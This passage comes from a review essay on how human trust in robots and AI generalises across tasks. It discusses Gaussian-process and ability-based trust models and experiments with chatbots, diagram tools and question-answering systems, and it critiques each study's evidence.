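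Some participants seem to have reasoned in this way. One explained that the robot had failed at the much easier task of getting round a stationary object, so it probably couldn't follow a moving one. Such remarks show that people can make this inference, but not how often they make it or how much it changes their trust.

### Trust as a function over a space of tasks

Many models of trust in robots give each person a single trust score, which rises after successes and falls after failures. Soh and colleagues replace the score with a function that assigns a level of trust to every task. In their main version the function is a *Gaussian process*, a standard statistical tool for learning an unknown curve from a few points. It works as follows:

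1. The model starts from a description in words, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". It replaces each word with a list of 50 numbers that reflects how people use the word in a large body of text, and averages the lists.
2. It compresses the average into three coordinates, so that each task becomes a point in a three-dimensional space. The compression is learned from participants' ratings and tends to put tasks close together if people's trust in them goes together.
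3. It calculates the similarity of each pair of tasks from the distance between their points: similarity = exp(−distance²). This is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for distant ones.
4. Every task has a hidden score, about which the person is uncertain. Trust is the probability of success that the score implies, Φ(m/√(v + noise)), where m is her best guess of the score, v is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A best guess of zero means 50 per cent trust.
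5. When the robot attempts a task, Bayes' rule changes the best guess for every task at once. Each change is proportional to the covariance between that task's score and the observed task's score, which before any evidence is simply their similarity. The change is upwards after a success and downwards after a failure, and larger if the outcome was unexpected.

The paper's formula for the third step is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), where x and x′ are the word averages of the two tasks and M is the compression matrix.

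For example, suppose a person starts with 50 per cent trust in every task, and both the variance and the noise are 1. She then sees the robot fail twice to pick up a lemon. The distances in the table are invented.

| Task | Distance from the lemon | Similarity | Trust after one failure | Trust after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the lemon | 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 25% |
| Pick up an apple | 0.3 | 0.91 | 35% | 27% |
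| Pick up a glass cup | 0.6 | 0.70 | 39% | 33% |
| Go to the door | 1.5 | 0.11 | 48% | 47% |

People's trust in the robot's ability to handle the apple falls almost as much as their trust in its ability to handle the lemon, even though the robot has never attempted the apple. Their trust in its ability to go to the door hardly changes.

The rule in the fifth step is much like the rational benchmark described earlier, in which a surprise on one task changes the estimate for another in proportion to their covariance. The simple benchmark used one covariance for all pairs of tasks, but here the covariance shrinks towards zero as the distance between tasks grows. The model therefore doesn't separately represent a general belief about the robot. Giving similarity a minimum, for example 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−distance²), would be one way to add it. Trust in going to the door would then fall to 43 per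 cent after the two failures, because part of the person's disappointment would concern the robot as a whole.

The formula also treats the apple as being as similar to the lemon as the lemon is to the apple, so similarity alone can't make success spread more easily in one direction. Soh and colleagues tried two solutions. One gave tasks that people expect to be hard a lower starting score. The other gave the model one imagined success and one imagined failure before the experiment began, to represent people's existing beliefs about robots, and this produced better predictions. Both methods rely on what people expect before the demonstration, which fits the suspicion that starting levels produced the effect of difficulty.

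### How well the models predict

The neural version doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule. It uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its past inputs, to learn from the data how each outcome should change trust. The hybrid version keeps the Gaussian process and adds a small neural network that corrects its updates. These corrections were sometimes large where the Bayesian update was close to zero, which the researchers take as a sign that trust isn't purely Bayesian.

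Soh and colleagues tested each model on people it hadn't been trained on, and then on tasks it hadn't been trained on. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.17 is about one point on the original seven-point scale.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
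| Single trust score | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian process, similarity only | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with imagined experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid model did best in all four tests, and on new tasks its error was about a point, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 points for a single trust score. Knowing which task a person is rating therefore helps, but similarity alone contributed little. The plain Gaussian process beat the single score by at most an eighth of a point, and did no better than it with new drivers. Adding people's starting expectations helped more in three of the four tests. The researchers scored the models on ratings from both before and after the demonstrations, so a model could do well just by predicting that people trust robots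 less with glass cups than with plastic ones. The table is therefore better evidence that trust differs between tasks than that it spreads more between similar ones.

Word descriptions are also a limited measure of similarity. After the robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 in going to the table and 0.61 in picking up a banana. But it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", which the robot could not do.

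A general language model can make similar predictions without being trained on the ratings. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) told a version of GPT-3.5 about the experiment, a participant's first ratings and what the robot did, then asked it to predict the later ratings. Its average error was 0.158, compared with 0.159 for the hybrid model. Everyday knowledge of which tasks are alike, picked up from text, seems to be about as useful as a space learned from the participants. The original data were public, though, so Zhang and Soh can't rule out that the model had seen them. A smaller model, FLAN-T5, did worse at first because it tended to copy people's first ratings, but it improved when the researchers reworded the question.

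### Tasks as demands on a robot's abilities

In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) model a task's difficulty as how much of each ability it requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model, a person believes that the robot's level of an ability lies within a range, and trusts the robot with a task if that level probably exceeds the requirement. A success can raise the bottom of the range, and a failure can lower the top. If a task needs several abilities, the model multiplies the probabilities, so a robot thought to lack any one of the abilities gets little trust.

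In the simplest case, only one ability matters, and a robot succeeds whenever it has enough of it. A person who considers every level of ability from 0 to 1 equally likely gives the robot a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at a task that requires 0.3 and a 20 per cent chance at one that requires 0.8. If she sees it succeed at a task that requires 0.6, she concludes that its level is between 0.6 and 1. She is then certain that it can do the easy task, and her estimate for the hard one rises to 50 per cent. If she had seen it fail at 0.6 instead, she would have ruled out success at the hard task and lowered her estimate for the easy one to 50 per cent.

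In this example, a success raises trust in both tasks by 30 percentage points. Success at the easy task now seems certain, while success at the hard one remains in doubt. This difference in the final level of trust is the asymmetry that Soh and colleagues describe. With other numbers, trust in the hard task could rise more than trust in the easy one.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues collected ratings from 284 people online and report that their model predicted trust in other tasks better than models based on word similarity. This makes sense if people think about what a task demands, because "park forwards in an empty lot" and "park backwards between cars" are worded similarly but need quite different levels of skill. The approach requires someone to specify which abilities each task needs, which is hard for driving and would be harder for a chatbot.

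### Capability and intention

People may also carry over a belief about what a robot is trying to do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with 400 people in an online game with a simulated drone. Half thought a robot chose where the drone went, and half thought another player did. In the first task, participants watched the drone search for targets in good or bad weather and saw how each search turned out. The researchers varied how capable the drone was and how willing it was to take risks. Participants then rated the drone on mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing any results from those tasks.

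Mapping required the same ability as searching, which was taking photographs in all weathers, but it didn't involve choosing between a safe and a risky location. Fire-fighting involved that choice but required a different ability. Xie and colleagues expected beliefs about capability to carry over mainly to mapping, and beliefs about risk-taking mainly to fire-fighting.

The results from the robot group fit this. Ratings of capability differed by an average of 14 points out of 100 between searching and mapping, and by 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Ratings of risk-taking differed by 22 points for the first pair and 16 for the second. A smaller gap means that people's beliefs about the two tasks were more alike. But the capability gap was only 3 points larger when the required ability changed completely, so people may have generalised a good deal from searching to fire-fighting, or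 may just have given similar answers throughout.

These gaps are again differences between levels, but the design allows a cleaner test because people were randomly assigned to see a capable or an incapable drone. If those who saw the capable drone rated it higher at fire-fighting than the other group rated theirs, that would be carryover. Xie and colleagues compare the two groups' ratings for searching, but for the later tasks they report only the gaps.

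Both beliefs helped predict whether people let the drone act by itself, even after accounting for their overall trust. Believing that the drone was willing to take risks made people who liked risk more likely to let it act by itself, and made people who didn't like risk less likely to. So two people could carry the same belief about the drone from searching to fire-fighting and reach opposite conclusions about whether to let it decide.

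### What people count as similar

Any model of how trust spreads between similar tasks depends on which tasks people see as similar, and a researcher may guess this wrongly. In an experiment by Zhang and Soh, 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty kitchen utensils and decided each time whether to let it continue. The arm could handle a spatula, a whisk and scissors but always dropped the knife. For one group, a plan based on a language model sometimes made the robot fail with the scissors on purpose, so that people would stop trusting it with the knife.

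This worked for most people. In that group, 9 of 32 let the robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 in a group whose robot never failed on purpose. Of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure, 18 fetched the knife themselves. The experiment didn't include an unrelated task after the scissors, so it can't show whether trust would have fallen less for one.

Five people who had chosen not to let the robot pass the whisk did trust it with the knife, contrary to the plan's assumption, which didn't take handle shape into account. They explained that the knife's handle looked like the spatula's, while the whisk's was shorter and seemed harder to hold.

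### Chatbots and the missing end of the gradient

The closest recent experiment with generative AI varied the difficulty of the tasks the AI failed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid to use it on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

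Participants' average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people thought that failure at an easy task implies failure at harder ones, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered bids clearly more. Those errors did lower people's general expectations of AI somewhat more, so people may have drawn the inference without acting on it. Averaging the bids over simple and complex diagrams could also hide a difference, because people who had seen errors only on complex diagrams might have bid less for those and more for the simple ones.

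All of this concerned diagrams, and Anthis and colleagues leave for later research whether the effect of errors spreads to other kinds of task, such as writing or coding. Biswas and colleagues tested only grammar, travel and photograph tasks, which have little in common. A 60-point difference in the AI's accuracy moved people's prior for the next task by about 5 points. Nobody seems to have measured the spread between similar chatbot tasks, such as checking sentences and proofreading a letter, so trust might spread much more between similar tasks or only slightly more. Similarity may well matter less for chatbots than for robots. People can see that a robot grips with its hand and travels on its wheels, so they can tell that a weak grip needn't stop it from reaching the door. Chatbot users see nothing comparable to show them which of its abilities are separate.

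## What people infer from a single right or wrong answer

The user probably learned more about the AI from some of the ten grammar answers than from others. If the AI accepted "she go to school", the user might doubt everything else it does, but if it misjudged a "whom", her opinion of it might not change. Two sets of experiments have tested how much people infer from a single answer, and in both the amount depended heavily on the question.

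### When one answer changes expectations for another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, chemistry and moral philosophy. The survey didn't name a model, so participants knew almost nothing else about the AI.

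The researchers define the *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to question x′. The effect of seeing an answer can differ for each pair of questions, which a single trust score would not allow.

For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimates at all. Widespread resetting would produce this result, but so could rational updating, because one answer is very little evidence. In the earlier worked example, a rational user lowered her prior for the next task by only about 2 points after a single wrong answer, and someone who rounds their estimates would report no change. Some participants may also have repeated their first estimate to seem consistent.

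To find the pairs that did change people's minds, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses and used its predictions to choose further pairs. They then tested it on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time. A simple model given only whether the AI's answer was right did so 60 per cent of the time, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task did so 69 per cent of the time. BERT's result probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers took the test pairs from those it had rated most and least likely to change beliefs.

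Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. As with automated aids, the wrong answers may just have been more surprising, so the difference needn't be a bias against AI.

Failures may also spread more widely than successes. The simple model based on whether the questions shared a task ranked pairs correctly 68 per cent of the time after right answers, but only 56 per cent after wrong answers, not much better than guessing. This would make sense if people apply a success mainly to the same kind of task but a failure to many kinds. The user would then expect worse help with the Lisbon trip after seeing grammar mistakes, but wouldn't expect better help after seeing grammar successes. Vafa and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and 492 specially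 selected pairs are not enough to establish it.

Difficulty seemed to matter too. According to BERT's predictions, people who see an AI correctly answer a basic question about colour are unlikely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question, but they probably would if it got the colour question wrong. One participant who changed their mind explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

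### Whether a better model can do worse

People who generalise wrongly may use an AI for tasks it does badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good as the first at everything. But a user might conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. She would give the first only the arithmetic it can do.

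To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers tested eight of them on 500 pairs of questions. They used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in a model's answer to the second question after seeing its answer to the first, and checked whether the second answer was right. If people's confidence is b, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where α is the weight on mistakes. This weight represents a user who gives the AI a question only if her confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so a weight of 1 means a threshold of 50 per cent and a weight of 99 means a threshold of 99 per cent.

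GPT-4 scored best at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because larger models can give people false confidence.

However, nobody chose any questions in this analysis, and the scoring method can produce the reversal by itself. The researchers divide each model's score by the highest score it could have had. At the 99 per cent threshold, this removes nearly all the credit for making fewer mistakes, so the result mainly reflects how confident people are in the wrong answers. People see a better model succeed more often, which makes them more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

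The table compares two published results with an invented case. In the invented case, people are 65 per cent confident about any question after seeing a success and 55 per cent confident after a failure, and the AI's answer to one question does not help predict its answer to the other. Alpaca is a small model from 2023.

| Threshold | GPT-4 | Alpaca | Invented AI, right 80% of the time | Invented AI, right 40% of the time |
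|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 | 0.578 | 0.482 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 | 0.380 | 0.411 |

Of the two invented AIs, the better one makes a third as many mistakes as the other but still scores worse at 99 per cent. People in this example don't distinguish between questions, so they can't have misjudged which ones the AI is good at. The published differences at 99 per cent are also tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. A better model could do worse in practice, as the calculus example shows, but the test doesn't show that GPT-4 did.

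The paper's individual examples are better evidence that people generalise wrongly. For example, people who saw a correct answer to a question about saving and spending became more confident that the AI could do a basic sum. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered that question correctly but got the sum wrong.

### Ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest a reason why some answers change people's minds more than others. They think people judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil from a test. In their *ability model*, whoever answers the questions has a single level of ability, and each question has a level of difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Two more conditions determine how informative each answer is:

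- A strong candidate's success rate, divided by a weak candidate's, is larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Success on a hard question is therefore better evidence of high ability.
- A weak candidate's failure rate, divided by a strong candidate's, is larger on easy questions than on hard ones. Failure on an easy question is therefore better evidence of low ability.

(The paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but its predictions need this version.)

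Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would get 98 per cent of easy questions right, 85 per cent of medium ones and 60 per cent of hard ones. A weak one would get 80, 45 and 20 per cent right. Before seeing any answers, she expects the AI to get 65 per cent of medium questions right.

| The one answer she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected accuracy on medium questions |
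|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 55% | 67% |
| Hard question, right | 75% | 75% |
| Easy question, wrong | 9% | 49% |
| Hard question, wrong | 33% | 58% |

Models of trust in robots make similar use of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux add the idea of *human projection*, in which people judge how hard a question is for an AI partly by how hard it is for humans:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

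If λ is 1, people assume that whatever is hard for humans is equally hard for the AI. If λ is 0, they judge correctly how hard tasks are for the AI.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured a question's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023) got 82 per cent right and did nearly as well on the ones people found hard.

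In December 2023, 911 people tried ten of the questions each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned small bonuses for accurate predictions. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, estimates fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and 65 per cent of the hardest.

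The smaller fall for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it, or that they think of it as a very able human. To compare these explanations, the researchers looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for other people fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as the fall for ChatGPT. This slightly favours the second explanation, but people who give high estimates have little room to go higher on easy questions, which would reduce the fall anyway.

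The next stage tested what people infer from one answer. Each participant made an estimate for a very hard question, saw whether ChatGPT or the person had got another very easy or very hard question right, and then estimated again. In the researchers' regressions on about 800 people who judged ChatGPT, a success on a hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For people who judged a human, the figures were 16 and 11 points.

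Similarity may explain part of the first result, as Dreyfuss and Raux recognise. Participants were always predicting a hard question, so a success on another hard question was also a success on a similar one. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, since it should make a failure on an easy question count for less. That makes the 5 points better evidence for the ability model, although the estimate is less precise. The researchers also had to replace more participants in the failure groups, where more people failed a comprehension question.

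The simple rational model described earlier can explain both results, so people need not have the whole ability model in mind. In the simple model, a user changes her estimate by a fixed share of the surprise. If she expects the AI to get 90 per cent of easy questions and 65 per cent of hard ones right, an easy failure is a surprise of 90 points and a hard failure is one of 65. A hard success is a surprise of 35 points and an easy success is one of 10. So she would react more to easy failures than to hard ones, and more to hard successes than to easy ones, as the participants did. The results count against a model in which every success adds the same amount to an overall score and every failure subtracts the same amount. How much a person carries over from grammar to the trip therefore depends on which seven sentences the AI got wrong, as well as on its score of three out of ten.

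### Choosing between people and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux show that people who assume a question is as hard for an AI as it is for humans would never settle on using the AI for only one of two kinds of question. Once it beats humans at one kind, they infer that it is more capable than humans and expect it to do better at the other kind too.

Participants in the *adoption experiment* chose either a person or an AI to answer each of 60 practice questions, and saw whether the answer was right. People got 78 per cent of the easy questions right and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI got 66 per cent of each. Participants then decided who would answer ten more of each kind. The best decision was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones.

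One group saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw it presented as a "black box". Of the 59 people in the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose the AI for everything and 55 per cent made the best choice. Of the 58 people in the black-box group, 15 per cent chose the AI for everything and 73 per cent made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux take this as a sign that presenting an AI as human-like encourages projection.

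So even in the Morgan group, most people chose the combination that complete projection rules out. Using the AI for everything was also an easy mistake to make. By the end of practice, the average member of this group had given about 14 easy questions to Morgan and 16 to people, so few that the AI would look at least as good as people about a quarter of the time by luck. The mistake also lowered scores by an average of only 1.2 right answers out of 20.

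Luck doesn't explain the difference between the groups, which remained after the researchers adjusted for the black-box group's lower initial expectations. But the finding that the black-box group made better choices needs to be replicated. The registered plan, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), set a sample of 300 to 320 people and predicted that fewer people in the black-box group would use the AI for everything and that more would make the best choice. The first sample, of 309 people, supported only the first prediction. The percentages above come from a second, smaller sample, for which Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school" because many people had misjudged which kind was harder.

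The first sample also gives some evidence on whether people keep separate beliefs about easy and hard questions. After practice, people in the Morgan group who gave the AI 10 points more on easy questions gave it 2.6 points more on hard ones, compared with 0.7 points more in the black-box group. Both figures would be higher if some people were consistently more optimistic than others, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

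### Mistakes that a person would not make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a human-checked library. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers picked five pairs of failures from real conversations. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey once explained where to install one and another time discussed brands of baby food. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as about equally useless, but thought that a reasonable person would be more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way than in the second.

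The 905 participants had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were both more reasonable for some participants and both less reasonable for the others. After the first useless answer, people who had seen a less reasonable one rated Dewey's accuracy about 14 points lower than the others did. At the end, 39 per cent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. In the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of them used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 per cent of the others, but these are only about 6 and 15 people.

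The answers in each pair weren't perfectly matched. On a scale from 1 to 5, parents rated the usefulness of the baby-food answer 1.24 on average and that of the car-seat installation answer 1.41. Differences this small are unlikely to explain a 14-point gap, and the researchers adjusted for them.

It is harder to say whether people overreacted. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people can learn little about Dewey from an odd mistake, because most of its answers are useful. But participants had seen only a handful of those answers. A chatbot that offers baby food to someone buying a car seat may well be worse at matching questions than one whose wrong answers are still about car seats. To find out, the researchers would need to compare several chatbots and check whether those that make the oddest mistakes also make the most mistakes.

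### When people have a longer record

A striking mistake may matter less once people have seen more of an AI's work. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. The researchers had expected them to, partly because of an earlier version of Dreyfuss and Raux's work. This may be because participants saw a summary of how many attempts had failed before they placed their bids. Someone who knows that a tool fails 30 per cent of the time has less need to judge its ability by the kind of mistake it makes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhuman pattern of abilities if they can see it clearly. People readily rely on calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but useless at language.

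*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI recommendation that seemed obviously wrong. On the next task, they changed their judgement in response to the AI 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent in other cases. But these apparent mistakes were concentrated among people who seldom changed their judgements anyway. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Another measure, how far people moved towards the AI's recommendation, still showed a small fall.

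### Whether human difficulty is a good guide

It may be entirely rational for a new user to start from what humans find hard, because she has little idea what is hard for an AI and would need a long time to learn about each task separately. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection an error.

Their data support this default better than their main comparison suggests. They also gave the 414 questions to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard's accuracy fell by 3 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty, almost exactly the drop people expected of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by only about 1 point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1, so its performance may have been at least somewhat related to human difficulty.

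A mistake on an easy task can also help tell a weak AI from a strong one, even if how hard people find a task has little effect on the strong one's performance. The researchers' straight-line estimates imply the following failure rates.

| Question | GPT-4 fails | Bard fails | Bard's rate divided by GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it right | 2% | 26% | 13 |
| 90% of people get it wrong | 11% | 53% | 5 |

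A person who didn't know whether she was using GPT-4 or Bard would be right to treat a mistake on an easy question as stronger evidence that it was Bard than a mistake on a hard one. These ratios are rough because GPT-4 failed so few easy questions.

Projection gave people wrong expectations of ChatGPT. They expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right, but it got only around 80 per cent, and they underestimated how well it would do on the hardest. Errors on easy questions may do the most harm, since people probably check those answers least.

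In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues mixed human and AI answers to chemistry and logic questions without telling participants which were which. The more confident participants were that a human would get the next question right, the more often the human did. For AI, the relationship was less clear. Researchers may also wrongly expect a language model that responds like a person in one psychology experiment to generalise to related experiments as a person would, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026).

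The models in both sets of experiments date from 2023 or early 2024. In more recent work, how hard people find a task usually predicts AI errors moderately well. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and language models' average accuracy. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on 19 pairings of a language with a text-analysis task, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between their scores, or 0.47 for GPT-5. The *RIDE* figure pools many models, which evens out differences between them, so human difficulty is probably a poorer guide to the mistakes of the particular AI someone is using.

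Some kinds of work show no such link. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how AI marks short school answers, found that AI was no more reliable on questions where human markers agreed with one another. But markers can also disagree because the marking scheme is vague, so their disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

These studies use different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether human difficulty has become a better or worse guide since 2023. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of AI models on Dutch word puzzles, suggests how it might become worse. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong, while Aya Expanse 32B, a smaller model, solved 17.8 per cent. *The Shared Word* examined GPT-5.6 Sol's successes on these puzzles and found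 no single cause. If an AI can solve most of the problems that defeat people, they no longer learn much from seeing it get a hard question right, and they have less evidence for guessing where it will fail.

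## Experiments that mix two kinds of question

A person who finishes a grammar exercise and then opens a travel task has an obvious moment to reconsider their beliefs about the AI. Many conversations have no such moment because the user switches back and forth between topics like these. When researchers mixed two kinds of question in this way, the AI's mistakes on one kind made people more cautious about the other.

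### Five confident mistakes

In the betting game described earlier, Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer from a simulated AI was right, using the AI's stated confidence as a guide. ChatGPT wrote the 60 questions to sound answerable but leave out a key fact, so nobody could have known the answers. The researchers used these questions because participants had looked up the answers when they were given real trivia.

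The confidence figure was therefore the only useful information, and normally it was a good guide. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45 to 85 per cent when it was right and from 20 to 55 per cent when it was wrong. Someone who noticed this could judge about 91 per cent of the answers correctly without reading the questions. The 39 people in the control group, who saw only answers of this sort, judged 89 per cent correctly.

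Another 30 people saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones given with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, then 45 more normal ones. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the mistakes, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Other groups saw between one and nine mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
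|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the recovery very slow, but these figures show hardly any. People who had seen five mistakes were still betting 5.3 cents at least 25 questions later. By then they judged 90 per cent of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group's 92 per cent, but they still bet less than the control group did.

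People who saw the AI make confident mistakes probably lost some trust in its confidence figures, not just in its answers. Another group saw five right answers in which the AI gave only 10 to 40 per cent confidence. They also bet less than the control group, although the effect was smaller than after confident mistakes.

### How much of the loss spread

In the version that mixed mathematics with trivia, a label showed the type of each question. The AI failed only at mathematics for 31 people and only at trivia for another 31. After these failures, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question the AI had got wrong and by 0.53 cents on the other type. Both drops were statistically significant. About 56 per cent of the loss therefore carried over to the other type.

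These figures pool the two groups, and Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report whether failing at mathematics had a larger effect than failing at trivia. People bet an average of 5.0 cents on the failed type and 5.4 on the other. That gap is about the same size as the difference between the two drops, which suggests that people began by betting similar amounts on both types.

The 56 per cent is a rough figure, since it comes from only 62 people and fatigue could account for part of both drops. If fatigue had lowered every bet by 0.2 cents, for example, the share that spread would be 0.33/0.74, or 45 per cent. But the control group in the main experiment bet slightly more as the game went on, so fatigue probably wasn't lowering the bets.

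In the simple rational model described earlier, a person would carry over 56 per cent of a change in belief if they were slightly more unsure about the AI's overall ability than about its ability in each subject, which is reasonable for someone who met the AI a few minutes ago. This is at least as much as people carried over in the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where the published tables imply a figure between a sixth and a half. The difference may be due to the lack of a boundary between tasks, or to distrust of the confidence figure, which would lower bets on everything.

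Perhaps more surprisingly, much of the loss stayed within one type of question. The game took less than seven minutes on average, or about seven seconds a question, and the questions made no sense, so participants can hardly have thought about the subject matter. A label was apparently enough for people to judge mathematics and trivia partly separately. Chatbot users get no such labels, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that real requests may not divide so neatly. Anthis and colleagues, who studied errors in AI-generated diagrams, say it is unclear how far findings from simple question-answering systems like this one apply to generative AI.

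### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied what people do when they can check only half of an AI's answers. A simulated AI named pictures of shapes for half of the 300 participants and pictures of animals for the other half. Participants said whether they thought each name was accurate. Familiar pictures, such as a triangle or a horse, alternated with unfamiliar ones, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or an invented shape called a "Scleratice". Unlike participants in the betting game, who learned the truth after every question, these participants got no feedback.

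People could easily check the AI's answers on the familiar pictures, judging them correctly for 99.7 per cent of the shapes and 90 per cent of the animals. On the unfamiliar pictures they were right about half the time, no better than chance. They therefore had feedback that they would otherwise have lacked, but only on the familiar pictures.

The experiment had three phases of ten pictures each. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first and third phases, and 20 per cent in the second. People were more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture if it had correctly named the familiar picture just before. The odds of accepting were 1.62 times as high as after a mistake for shapes, and 1.56 times as high for animals. Someone who accepted 50 per cent of the names after a mistake would therefore accept about 62 per cent for shapes, and 61 per cent for animals, after a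 right answer. Pareek and colleagues don't report how often people accepted the names for unfamiliar pictures in each phase.

The exact ratios are doubtful. For animals, the paper reports a ratio of 1.56, but its regression coefficient implies 1.78. For shapes, the reported margin of error, 1.58 to 1.67, is too narrow for 2,250 yes-or-no answers, which would give roughly 1.4 to 1.9. Even with that wider margin, chance is unlikely to explain the result.

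It is less clear what people were reacting to. Some participants said they trusted the AI more on an unfamiliar animal if it had just got a familiar one right, and the researchers conclude that people adjusted from picture to picture. But most of the AI's mistakes on familiar pictures came in the second phase, and the analysis doesn't account for the phase. People who gradually lost trust in the AI during the second phase, without paying special attention to the latest picture, would produce much the same result. Comparing pictures within a phase could separate the two explanations.

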